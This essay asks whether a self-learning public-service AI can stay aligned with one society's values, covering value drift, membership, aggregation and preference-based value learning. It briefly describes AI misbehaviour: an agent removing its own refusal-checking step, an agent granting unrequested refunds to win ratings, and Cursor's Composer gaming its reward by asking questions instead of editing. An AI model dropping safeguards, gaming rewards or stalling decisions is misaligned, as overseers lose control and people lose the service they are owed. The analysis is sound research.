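# Can a self-learning AI system be kept aligned with the values of one society?

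## What would it mean for a self-learning system to be aligned with one society?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve. Much of it concerns systems that serve either a single user or all of humanity, and that don't change after release. The problem changes when the system keeps changing through experience, and when it serves one society with its own laws, disagreements and neighbours. Somebody then has to write down what that society values, get the system to follow those values, and check years later whether it still does.

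Suppose the government of a small country runs one assistant for all public services. Residents write to it about housing benefit, school places, residence permits and parking fines. It answers questions, fills in forms and settles simple claims, while civil servants handle the difficult ones. It also learns from its own cases, so it handles claims more smoothly as it gains experience. Parliament has approved a page of values for it: treat like cases alike, tell people plainly what the law allows them, keep their affairs private, and give more help to those who cannot cope with forms. This page is the target, meaning the stated description of the society's values that the system has to follow.

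### How developers align a model

The assistant would run on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network influences the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* defines learning as what happens when a model updates those weights.

After training a model on enormous amounts of text, developers shape its behaviour in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example answers; for the assistant, these might be a few thousand letters by experienced caseworkers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to the same question in which somebody has marked one as better, so that it becomes more likely to give answers like that one. A related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such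 comparisons to build a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. All this normally happens before release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not itself change its weights.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) starts from the common view of alignment as a principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests. It defines the alignment error as ‖V − M‖, the distance between a person's values, V, and the assistant's model of those values, M. Alignment on this account is a matter of degree, and it can change when either the person's values or the assistant's model changes.

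### What changes when a system learns on its own

A self-learning system changes its own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience, without people choosing each piece of training data. Researchers mostly call such systems self-evolving agents, an agent being a model that takes actions as well as producing text. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put the process into one line, much as *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) had defined it:

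θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is everything in the system that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. The trajectory τ records one task as a sequence of situations and actions, from the first letter to the final reply. The feedback r comes afterwards, either from outside (a resident's rating, a successful appeal) or from the system grading its own work. The function f takes all three and returns θ′, the version that will handle the next task, so after many tasks the system is the result of many such updates.

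For the public-service assistant, each of the four parts could change in an unremarkable way:

- The model changes when the system collects last month's highly rated replies and trains its own weights on them.
- The memory changes when, after several incomplete claims from seasonal workers, the system stores a note to ask for the employer's letter at the outset.
- The tools change when it writes a small program that works out housing benefit from rent and income, and runs that program on every later claim.
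- The workflow changes when it drops the step in which a second copy of the model checks each refusal, because the check rarely altered anything and slowed the replies.

A busy official might approve all four. The last one removes a safeguard.

The division into four is now fairly standard, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same headings. There is less agreement on which systems count as self-learning. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as learning only once it changes what the system does later, so an assistant that merely archives its letters has not learned. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the agent itself must decide when to change and what to modify, without human approval at each step. That would exclude an assistant whose ministry schedules monthly retraining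 on whatever cases have come in. The wider definition includes this assistant, and it should for the present question, because nobody in the ministry has read those cases either.

Shao and colleagues also write down what designers usually want from f, which is the largest possible total of u(τ, r) over all tasks, where u is some measure of performance. The society's values do not appear anywhere in that expression. If u rewards fast replies and satisfied residents, f will keep whatever produced speed and satisfaction. Shao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds to good ratings, and which starts to offer refunds that no one asked for. (Their experiments on whether real systems do such things belong with the evidence on drift.)

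*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the loop, which leaves room for a correction by splitting f into stages. The system acts, receives feedback and proposes a set of candidate changes. Each candidate is scored for usefulness and separately checked against an authorisation condition, and the system may then commit, revise, ignore or quarantine the change. In the example, dropping the second check on refusals would score well for usefulness but could still fail authorisation. The authorisation condition is the obvious place to include a society's target, but it works only as far as somebody has translated that target into conditions. As Chen and colleagues point out, a change can satisfy every control in force and still violate a requirement that nobody included.

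### The question in exact form

Let θₜ be the system after t updates, and let S be a stated set of situations. Write B(θₜ, s) for what the system does in situation s, and V(s) for what the target requires there. With a measure of distance d and a tolerance ε, the system is aligned with the society if

d(B(θₜ, s), V(s)) ≤ ε for every time t and every situation s in S.

Nobody can check this condition, or even give it a meaning, before settling the target, the measure of distance and the set of situations.

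The target in the example is incomplete, even though parliament approved it. "Treat like cases alike" does not settle whether a late claim from a hospital patient is like a late claim from someone who forgot. To apply the phrase, somebody has to rank the possible decisions by how well they serve it. Such a ranking is the grounding of a value, and producing one for a whole society is a separate problem.

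We could measure distance by the share of claims that a panel of caseworkers would have decided differently, or by the amount of money wrongly paid or withheld. These measures can give very different results. On the first, an assistant that wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred is as far from the target as an assistant that wrongly grants one in a hundred, but I doubt many residents would see them as equal. The tolerance ε has no meaning until we choose a measure.

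The condition above has to hold in every situation on the list because an average can hide failures that affect one group. Suppose speakers of a minority language bring 2 per cent of the cases and the assistant mishandles half of those cases. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is only 1 per cent. An official who relaxes the condition to an average should at least take the average separately for each group. The list also goes out of date, for example when a new tool lets the assistant do things that no earlier test covered or a flood brings claims that no one foresaw.

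The requirement of alignment at "every time t" is harder for a self-learning system to meet than for a fixed one, because small changes can add up. Suppose each update shifts the assistant's behaviour by 0.1 percentage points on some measure, too little for anyone to notice, and the tolerance is 5 points. If the assistant starts on target and every shift goes the same way, fifty updates use up the tolerance. If the shifts go randomly up and down, the typical distance from the target grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so it takes about 2,500. Feedback with a steady bias, such as residents' preference for hearing yes, brings the number closer to fifty. In both cases, comparing each version only with the previous one would miss the drift.

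A society's values, which this section has so far treated as fixed, also change over time, so the distance between the system and its target can grow even if the system stays the same. Drift is the system's movement away from its target, while value change is a shift in the society's own values. Both can produce the same test score, but drift calls for restoring the system's old behaviour, whereas value change may call for giving it up.

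### How a society differs from a user and from humanity

An AI system with a single user can ask that user what they want. If a personal assistant books the wrong kind of holiday, its owner can correct it, and the correction is authoritative because the holiday was the owner's to choose. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, each simulated person likewise has their own assistant, which keeps a running estimate of that person's values.

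The public-service assistant has one set of rules for everybody, but residents disagree about what those rules should be. Some want leniency for late claims, others think it is unfair to those who filed on time, and both groups pay for the benefit through their taxes. An applicant's five-star rating is evidence of what that applicant liked, but it does not override a neighbour's view of how to spend public money. The usual feedback therefore comes from only one of the parties, and collecting more ratings does not fix this if people with refused claims leave ratings and satisfied taxpayers never do.

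Unlike humanity as a whole, a society has outsiders who are affected by its decisions but have no vote. They include foreign workers applying for residence permits and people in towns across the border who depend on a shared river. A system aligned only with what citizens want may treat these people badly while meeting the formal condition perfectly. But a country already has institutions for making decisions when people disagree. Its courts can overturn the assistant's ruling on a benefit claim, and its parliament can rewrite the page of values. Humanity has no legislature with comparable authority, so one society is an easier target in at least this respect, though laws cover only part of what people value and can be unjust.

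### How far deployed systems learn by late 2026

Most deployed models do not yet update their weights while in use, and Chen and colleagues described them in October 2026 as largely static. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. Another is commercial. Gabe Goodhart, who leads IBM's work on open AI technology, argues in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust a model because what worked yesterday works today, and that a model that learns continuously might behave differently for different users.

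AI models can already edit other models' weights in the laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adjusted a small language model's weights to repair a known fault, raising its score on a mathematics test sixfold. The models it altered were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The idea that a model might rewrite its own weights this way is still speculation.

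Self-learning has, however, reached ordinary products through memory. OpenAI dates the first saved memories in ChatGPT to 2024 and has since added a background process, "dreaming", that selects what to remember from past conversations. Users can read and correct the resulting summary, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process of the same name for businesses, as a research preview. The process reviews agents' past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and rewrites the agents' memory. Customers choose whether changes take effect automatically or wait for a person's review.

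Anthropic's process pools lessons across agents. This is the important feature for a public service because one resident's case could change how the assistant treats the next resident, who would have no way of knowing.

Some agents also write their own tools. Nous Research says its *Hermes Agent*, which anyone can install, creates reusable skills from experience and revises them as it works, but this description does not establish how good the revisions are. Workflow learning is harder to find in products. Anthropic's process comes close, since it identifies procedures that several agents have converged on.

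People disagree about whether learning will stay in memory or move into the weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the case for memory, which is that if a model can hold six months of working experience in the text it reads before answering, developers may never need to change its weights for it to learn a job. But it also argues that laboratories waste their most valuable data by not training on deployment. The outcome matters to a government because officials can read a memory file but not a model's weights.

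The clearest exception to static weights is Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrains it on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, the fifty updates in the earlier calculation would take a little over ten days.

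People built the loop and can stop it, so Composer doesn't meet the stricter definition of a self-evolving agent. It meets the wider one because no one selects the individual sessions. Composer has also shown how learning from users can go wrong. Part of the reward depended on Composer's code edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. A public-service assistant that lost points for every overturned decision could similarly avoid the penalty by asking the applicant for one more document instead of deciding.

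Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, since the method learns from whoever uses the model. In principle, those users could be the residents of a country. The assistant would then learn from how residents react to its letters, and an angry reply to a lawful refusal would count as evidence against lawful refusals.

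## Who belongs to the society, and what counts as its interests?

If nobody decides who counts, the people who write to the assistant most often become the society it serves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong in roughly this way in 2016. It learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter, and a persistent minority taught it to be obscene, although many people did not want that.

Tay is one example in a broader argument by Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), denies that a society has one set of aggregate values waiting for a machine to find. Designers have to make three decisions, and the values they end up with depend on all of them:

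- Standing: whose values go into the process?
- Measurement: how does anyone find out what those values are?
- Aggregation: how do many people's values become one guide to action?

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values only implicitly, so aggregation happens even when nobody has planned it.

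Designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because any procedure for deciding who belongs needs a first group of people to consult. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. An assistant that tried to identify its own society would also have to start by asking people its designers had chosen.

### Citizens, residents, children and future members

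Baum says someone has "standing" if their ethical views are included in the process that sets a system's values. But members of a society can have interests without having views about them. A newborn, for example, has a strong interest in having a home but no opinion about housing benefit. The designers of the public-service assistant therefore have to ask, for every group, whether its members help to choose the target and whether the target protects their interests.

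Counting all residents rather than only citizens can change which values the AI system should be aligned with, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose that 85 per cent of a country's adults are citizens and 15 per cent are foreign residents, and the question is whether newcomers should qualify for housing benefit after one year. If 45 per cent of citizens and 90 per cent of foreign residents say yes, the proposal fails among citizens but passes among all adult residents with just under 52 per cent (0.85 × 45 + 0.15 × 90 = 51.75).

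Citizens can argue that they already hold the vote and will probably live longest with the result. Foreign residents can answer that they pay the same taxes and receive the same letters. Many emigrants, by contrast, keep their vote in a country whose schools and parking rules no longer affect them. One compromise, suggested by the legal meaning of standing, is to let a person's say depend on their connection with the subject. Someone who paid pension contributions for twenty years before moving abroad has a real stake in the pension rules and almost none in parking fines, while a seasonal worker may have a real stake in parking fines and almost none in pensions. But somebody then has to judge the connection on every subject, and a group that keeps losing those judgments is effectively a second class of member.

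About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen and cannot vote. Baum thinks leaving them out could skew a system's values, because the young differ from their elders on some questions, such as acceptance of gay, lesbian and transgender people. He also thinks it may matter less as long as parents count, since parents invest heavily in their children. Relying on parents works for questions like school places, but less well when a sixteen-year-old asks the assistant how to claim support after leaving home and the parents want to know about it.

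A similar problem arises with people whose values seem unfit to include. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals, and few of us would want a violent offender to help train a system that handles restraining orders. But somebody has to define who is unfit, and past definitions of madness and deviance give us reason to doubt they would do it well.

Baum sees more at stake with people who do not exist yet. Studies typically find that people care less about later events than about present ones, so a system that learns only from the living will learn to neglect future people. Some accept that consequence. The economist Stephen Marglin, for example, held in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. To give future members a say, the country would have to appoint a proxy and decide how much weight to give it. If every future person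 had one vote, they would far outnumber the living. Aligning the assistant with a single society also creates a circularity, because the assistant handles residence permits and its decisions help determine who the future members will be.

Baum also asks whether animals and AI systems should count as members. If a sufficiently advanced AI deserved a vote, its owner could copy it until the copies outnumbered the human population. A benefits office in 2026 doesn't have to settle whether AI systems deserve votes, but the risk of copying is a reason not to define membership as "everyone who takes part".

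### What the target could consist of

Even if the country has agreed on who its members are, they don't have one consistent set of values to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would hurry, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy, and one could argue that either method had found her true view.

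Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity. A flood barrier that prevents 1 million euros of damage thirty years from now is worth 1 million divided by (1 + r)³⁰ today, where r is the discount rate. That is about 412,000 euros at 3 per cent, about 6.4 million at minus 6 per cent, and nothing at an infinite rate. An assistant advising on the barrier could arrive at any of these figures and cite a study to support its claim that it was following human values.

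So choosing what to measure means choosing a target. The differences between the candidates would show if, for example, the ministry wanted the assistant to search every claimant's bank records for signs of fraud.

**Opinions as polled.** A poll can count everyone in the sample equally and reach people who never write to the assistant. If it finds 65 per cent in favour of the search, most of them are probably thinking of a cheat rather than their own bank statements. A yes or no answer also does not show how strongly anyone feels. The other 35 per cent may be mildly uneasy or may feel that the state is reading their diaries.

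The assistant could also watch what people do, and a self-learning system collects a lot of this evidence. But the same behaviour can fit many preferences. A resident who abandons a claim at the third form may not want the money, or may be unable to cope with forms. The log looks the same in both cases, but Parliament's page of values calls for extra help for someone who cannot cope.

**Informed preferences** are those people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Support might fall to 40 per cent if people in the sample learned that the search would catch 1,000 cheats and wrongly freeze the payments of 4,000 honest families. Using informed preferences corrects for ignorance, but it gives power to whoever writes the briefing, and the ministry would pick different facts than a tenants' union would. It also doesn't correct for malice, because someone who wants foreigners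 refused may know exactly what a refusal does to them.

**Shared norms.** Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define norms as patterns of behaviour that a community maintains through approval and disapproval. Explicit norms are rules that people can put into words, including laws. Implicit norms are hard to word precisely, though members recognise a breach; the standard example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. An assistant that followed only the polls and the law would miss implicit norms. For example, caseworkers might always have telephoned a claimant before opening an investigation, though no rule required it. If the assistant searched bank records without that call, it would offend even people who had no objection to fraud checks.

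Language models have already absorbed much of this from text. Leibo and colleagues recall the puzzle of a cleaning robot that has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected such common sense to be hard to specify, but a developer can now tell a model to act as a human janitor would. A ministry could likewise tell its assistant to act like an experienced caseworker. The assistant would then copy caseworkers' faults as well as their tact, and if they had always been curter with speakers of the minority language, it might be too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour.

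**Law and constitution.** Unlike the other candidates, law has a procedure for reaching one answer while people still disagree. If the constitution requires a judge's warrant for each search, the 65 per cent have to win an amendment first. In the discussion under an online post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a retired manager of government computer systems proposed that an AI might derive a default set of human values from all constitutions, laws and regulations. He himself raised the objection that the Nazis passed laws too. The original poster still liked the idea, and would be very suspicious of any supposed consensus value that had never entered human political, cultural, economic or family traditions.

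The Nazi example rules out law as the only source of values. Law can still be one source among several, and a public authority has to treat it as one. A more common problem is that the law doesn't cover every situation. A statute may set the deadline for a claim but give no guidance on how to write to someone who missed it while in hospital.

**Material interests.** People argue less about whether health, safety, food, housing and schooling are good for them than about politics or religion. The economist Amartya Sen has described how people who have had little all their lives may learn to want little. Interests guard against this flaw, which affects every kind of preference. This target differs from the others in the case of the pensioner who refuses a heating allowance out of pride. Enrolling him would serve his interest in a warm flat, but he prefers to be left alone, and the law lets him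 decline. Interests also provide no rule for trading one person against another. Jailing an innocent man to calm a riot might serve the safety of everyone else. In the bank search, honest families' interest in being paid on time conflicts with all residents' interest in recovering the money, and resolving that conflict requires a further principle.

**What people would want on reflection.** *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, goes furthest beyond what people say. It concerns a future machine powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't give him what he wants, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. A group's extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought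 faster", and if we had become more like the people we wish to be and had developed further together. The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many agree strongly and few are opposed.

This target can rule out a practice that the whole society now accepts, provided its members would come to regret it. If most people would be ashamed of the bank search after seeing its effects for ten years, the target rules it out, even though it is popular and even if it is lawful. None of the other candidates reliably reaches that result. However, no one can check the extrapolation by asking people. Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now, and he warns human beings against going far. On his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disrees, his disagreement is final, and one shouldn't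 believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protest. A ministry that deployed an assistant with this target today would be making the same claim about the society's members.

Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, a view that in the extreme would mean the end of humanity. Reflecting in groups isn't reliable either, because groups are prone to conformity and to favouring their own. A designer has to decide whether people reflect alone or together, and for how long, and these choices affect the result as much as the wording of a poll does.

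For a benefits office, the candidates seem to serve different purposes. Law has to come first, and norms and interests can guide the assistant where the law leaves room. Polls and informed preferences are better evidence for changing the law than for deciding a claim, since no applicant's housing should depend on a recent survey. Extrapolation is useful in its most modest form, which is asking whether residents would accept a rule once someone had explained it to them.

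### Who may speak for the society

One procedural reason to base an AI system's values on society's is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. Baum replies that programmers who build such a system still exercise power when they choose whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can reduce this influence but not remove it, so the practical question is who has authorised them to make those choices.

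The buyer of a system is an obvious candidate, but other people may teach it. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes a hypothetical AI adviser that the Pentagon bought to help an American platoon win with few avoidable casualties. But the adviser learns from a lieutenant and several sergeants, who have their own careers and fears, and its learning may not take civilians on the battlefield into account at all. In the public-service example, parliament approves the page of values and the ministry pays, but the system learns daily from caseworkers and applicants. People who give a self-learning system feedback can gradually displace those who had authority over it.

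China's government has answered the question by law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values. It also requires measures against discrimination and forbids content that, among other things, incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes ethnic hatred. Services that can sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard in force since November 2025 gives providers more detailed categories of unacceptable output.

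China's official list of core socialist values has twelve entries: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Most of these words could also appear on a Swiss or Canadian list. The Chinese target is distinctive because the party-state controls what each word requires in practice. A model that criticised one-party rule in the name of democracy would break the law, even though democracy is on the list.

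Projects in Switzerland and the United States have instead involved members of the public in a model's charter. The contrast is not simply between state and people, because the page of values in the example also comes from a state, and a panel of volunteers has no mandate from those who did not take part. A government may also describe its people's values accurately without asking them. The more important difference is whether a wrong description can be corrected. Voters can replace a parliament that has misjudged them, and newspapers can report the mistake. If the body that sets the target also decides which criticism may circulate, an error can last indefinitely, and the feedback that reaches a learning system will lack the complaints that might have exposed it.

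### One society, or principles for everyone?

Some theorists would reject the project at this point and ask for principles that hold everywhere. Their argument, in the tradition of the political philosopher John Rawls, starts from the fact that reasonable people keep disagreeing about morality however long they argue. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful machine would mean ruling over those who disagreed. These theorists therefore look for principles that people with different moralities can each endorse as fair, whatever their reasons.

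One way to look for them is to search for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that believers and atheists, for example, each support for their own reasons. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be an applicant, a taxpayer or a foreigner at the border would hesitate to approve an assistant that served only taxpayers. A third way is voting and public debate, which add actual consent to hypothetical consent.

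This tradition allows for aligning an AI with the values of one nation. A society can have its own overlapping consensus, and an AI that follows its public principles of justice avoids much of the danger that some people will impose their values on others. But one society's principles may permit oppression or conflict with those of another society, and the technology may spread beyond its borders. These problems are reasons to look for global principles. Human rights are the usual proposal because people in very different traditions already defend them.

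Leibo and colleagues argue that what is appropriate depends on the community and the situation, so a joke that suits a comedy forum may be wrong in a technical-support forum run by the same company. They also reject the assumption behind much alignment research that people share some deep objective and disagree only because they have misunderstood one another. In their view, societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because they have ways of settling conflicts. Aiming for alignment may then do harm, since it may inevitably involve one group imposing its values on others.

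One society is too small a group for people who want fair principles for everyone, and too large for people who think standards belong to communities, because a country contains thousands of communities. The two sides disagree partly because they are thinking of different decisions. How warmly the assistant should address a pensioner in a mountain village is a local matter, but whether it may refuse to help her because of her religion should not vary from one community to another.

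*Values & Norms To Align AI*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, separates norms into three layers. The whole world would decide on a few minimal norms, as it does with basic human rights. States, or unions of states such as the EU, would add more substantive norms, and individuals and companies would choose the rest. One society's values would then form the middle layer, constrained by the global norms and leaving some choices to individuals and companies. The scheme does not settle which questions belong to which layer, and much of the political fighting would be over that.

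#### Outsiders and rival systems

Outsiders have the most direct complaint against aligning an AI with one society's values. Suppose two countries share a river, each uses an AI assistant to manage its reservoirs, and in a dry summer each country wants 60 per cent of the water. Even if both systems are perfectly aligned with their own societies, their combined demand will be 120 per cent of the water. Better alignment could make the conflict worse by removing officials who were less insistent and used to give way.

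Yudkowsky's argument for including all of humanity is partly an answer to this kind of conflict. He imagines cautious terrorists who are building a superintelligence and asks what advice they would give an American atheist with the same job. They would want to tell him to follow the Quran, but he would never listen. The best advice they could hope he would follow is to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow that advice himself. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise bases the machine's goals on what "currently existing humans" would want.

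The argument is strong for a machine that will decide everyone's future, and weaker for systems with less reach. People in Peru have no serious claim to help set the tone of another country's parking letters, but people downstream do have a claim on the reservoir system. Leibo and colleagues offer a useful reply, which is that neighbours can live together without sharing the same values if they have a way to settle disputes. Countries already use treaties, joint river commissions and courts for this. A national target can require the system to honour these arrangements and can give outsiders a right to be heard on subjects that affect them.

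#### Minorities and rulers

Minorities inside the society are more exposed, because they have no government of their own to negotiate for them. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal does not protect them. If 80 per cent of people cohered around one set of wishes and 20 per cent around another, the majority might exclude the minority altogether. He nevertheless refuses to write in a bill of rights. A machine would have to take the list from somebody, and if he wrote down ten rights himself, he expects he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard is a person who may look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off, but not steer it. (He also calls the essay obsolete in its own text, so it is better to read it as a set of problems than as a plan.)

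A single country is better placed on this point because its programmers do not have to invent a list of rights. Constitutions and treaties already contain such lists, courts interpret them, and there are procedures for amending them. These protections fail when a majority also controls the courts.

Rulers can also reshape the society that the system is supposed to follow. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone could bias an AI by changing the values it aggregates rather than its code. According to GCRI's summary, a manipulator might even alter the membership of society, through fertility policy or genocide. In a less extreme case, a government that expected to lose the argument over housing benefit could strip long-term emigrants of their say, or flood the assistant with ratings that support its position. Baum proposes using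 ethics to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable, since schools and campaigns also change values, and governance to act on the distinction. He also considers abandoning social choice and fixing the values in advance, but a manipulator could then target whoever fixes them.

#### A floor of human rights

One comment under *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* proposes that an AI should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other international human rights law as they stand today. The commenter expects this to rule out horrible results, though not to produce perfect values. Another participant replied that human rights law is so weakly enforced in practice that a machine which followed it rigidly would transform society, and that an authority which ignored those rights would have little use for such a machine.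 He meant this as a difficulty, but a persecuted minority would see it as the proposal's main attraction.

Agreeing on how much the floor should contain is harder. Rights against violence and arbitrary detention have wide support, but they would rarely help the assistant decide a claim. Rights to housing, health care and schooling would help more often, but governments disagree about them far more. Human rights also developed mainly to protect individuals against the state, so it is unclear how they apply to a commercial chatbot. They fit the public-service assistant better, because it acts for a state when it refuses a permit or stops a payment.

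A floor in the target has no effect unless somebody can enforce it. If the government alone interprets it, the ministry can decide that searching everyone's bank records respects privacy, and the assistant will learn that meaning of privacy. At least some of the people who interpret the floor must therefore be people the ministry cannot dismiss.

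## How can a society's values be put into a form a machine can use?

Once a country has decided whose values count, someone has to turn a value such as "treat like cases alike" into something a program can calculate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that officials could do this by writing out what each value requires: the requirements change with the context, hand-written descriptions are easy to get wrong, and methods that rely on value surveys need intensive human moderation. Inferring values from people's behaviour avoids the need for written descriptions, but many different goals can explain the same behaviour, as with the resident who abandons a claim at the third form.

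Most people find it easier to say which of two courses of action is better than to define fairness or give it a score, so researchers often ask them to compare options. Comparisons can also include mediocre options, whereas a program trained only on people's best decisions may not learn to tell a poor decision from a terrible one.

### Shared meanings, different weights

A group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has developed a detailed proposal along these lines. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) deals with single choices, such as which train to take. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to sequences of decisions, as a public service requires.

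The model starts with a grounding that the whole society shares, made up of one function for each value. The function gives every action in every situation a number, called a reward, and the sum of the rewards along a course of action shows how well it serves that value. With several values, each action has a list of rewards, or reward vector. One simulation concerns firefighters with two values, professionalism (following best practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). Preparing equipment that is not yet ready has the reward vector (0.5, −0.1), because it is good practice but delays the rescue.

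People then differ in how much each value matters to them. A member's value system is a list of weights that add up to 1. A firefighter with weights of 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity scores the preparation at 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. With the weights reversed, the score is only 0.02. In general, member j's score for a course of action τ is

Sⱼ(τ) = w₁G₁(τ) + w₂G₂(τ) + … + wₘGₘ(τ)

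where Gᵢ(τ) is the total reward for value i and the w's are that member's weights.

The model sorts members of the society into groups and gives each group one set of weights, because separate weights for each of five million residents would describe everyone without summarising their values. An assignment, β, records which group each member belongs to. The society's value system consists of the shared grounding, the group weights and the assignment. It has no single set of weights for the whole country, so it can represent disagreement between groups.

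Three measures show how good such a description is. They all use d, the share of compared pairs whose order differs between two rankings. Here n is the number of members, v is the shared ranking for one value, and vⱼ is member j's own ranking for that value. Pⱼ is member j's overall preferences, and P with a group's label is the preferences that follow from that group's weights.

- Coherence = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(v, vⱼ). It measures how well the shared meaning of a value matches what members think the value means.
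- Representativeness = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(P_β(j), Pⱼ). It measures how well the groups' weights reproduce their members' overall preferences.
- Conciseness = the smallest d(Pₖ, Pₗ) between any two groups k and l. If it is close to zero, at least two groups make nearly the same choices and one of them may be superfluous.

The learning problem is to find the grounding with the highest coherence and, given that grounding, the weights and groups that minimize (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness). More groups usually describe people better but overlap more.

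Representativeness is an average, so it can hide a neglected minority, just as the assistant's overall error rate can. A ministry would have to check the results for the worst-described members as well as the average.

### From answers to weights

The program needs a bridge between numerical scores and answers such as "I prefer the first". It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers τ to τ′ is

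p(τ, τ′) = exp S(τ) / (exp S(τ) + exp S(τ′))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The program adjusts the rewards and weights to make the answers members gave as probable as possible under the formula. To learn what the values mean, it applies the same formula to each value separately, with Gᵢ in place of S.

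Learning then goes as follows, with the settings from the firefighting simulation:

1. The program makes an initial estimate from a fixed set of comparisons. It puts each member in the group whose weights best predict that member's answers, adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the new groups, and repeats. A growing penalty keeps the meaning of the values ahead of the fit to overall preferences. Because this procedure can settle on a poor grouping, the program keeps several candidate solutions and now and then adds or removes a group at random. It moves on when coherence and representativeness reach 0.85.
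2. A simulated firefighter explores the burning building. It acts on the weights of a randomly chosen group, with some random actions mixed in, and the program stores what happens.
3. Every 500 steps, 11 members compare 300 pairs of the stored episodes. For each pair they say which episode serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The initial comparisons may not cover the situations that the learned behaviour leads to, and these new questions fill the gap.
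4. The program regroups the members, again adjusts the rewards and weights, and merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
5. It updates the policy, the rule that selects actions. A single neural network takes a set of weights as part of its input, so entering a different group's weights produces behaviour suited to that group. Exploration then continues, for 200,000 steps in all.

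This requires 1.32 million judgements, since 11 members each compare 300 pairs in each of 400 rounds. That comes to 88,000 judgements for each of the 15 members, or about 244 hours at ten seconds a pair. Simulated members can do this, but it would be too much to ask of a panel of residents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions.

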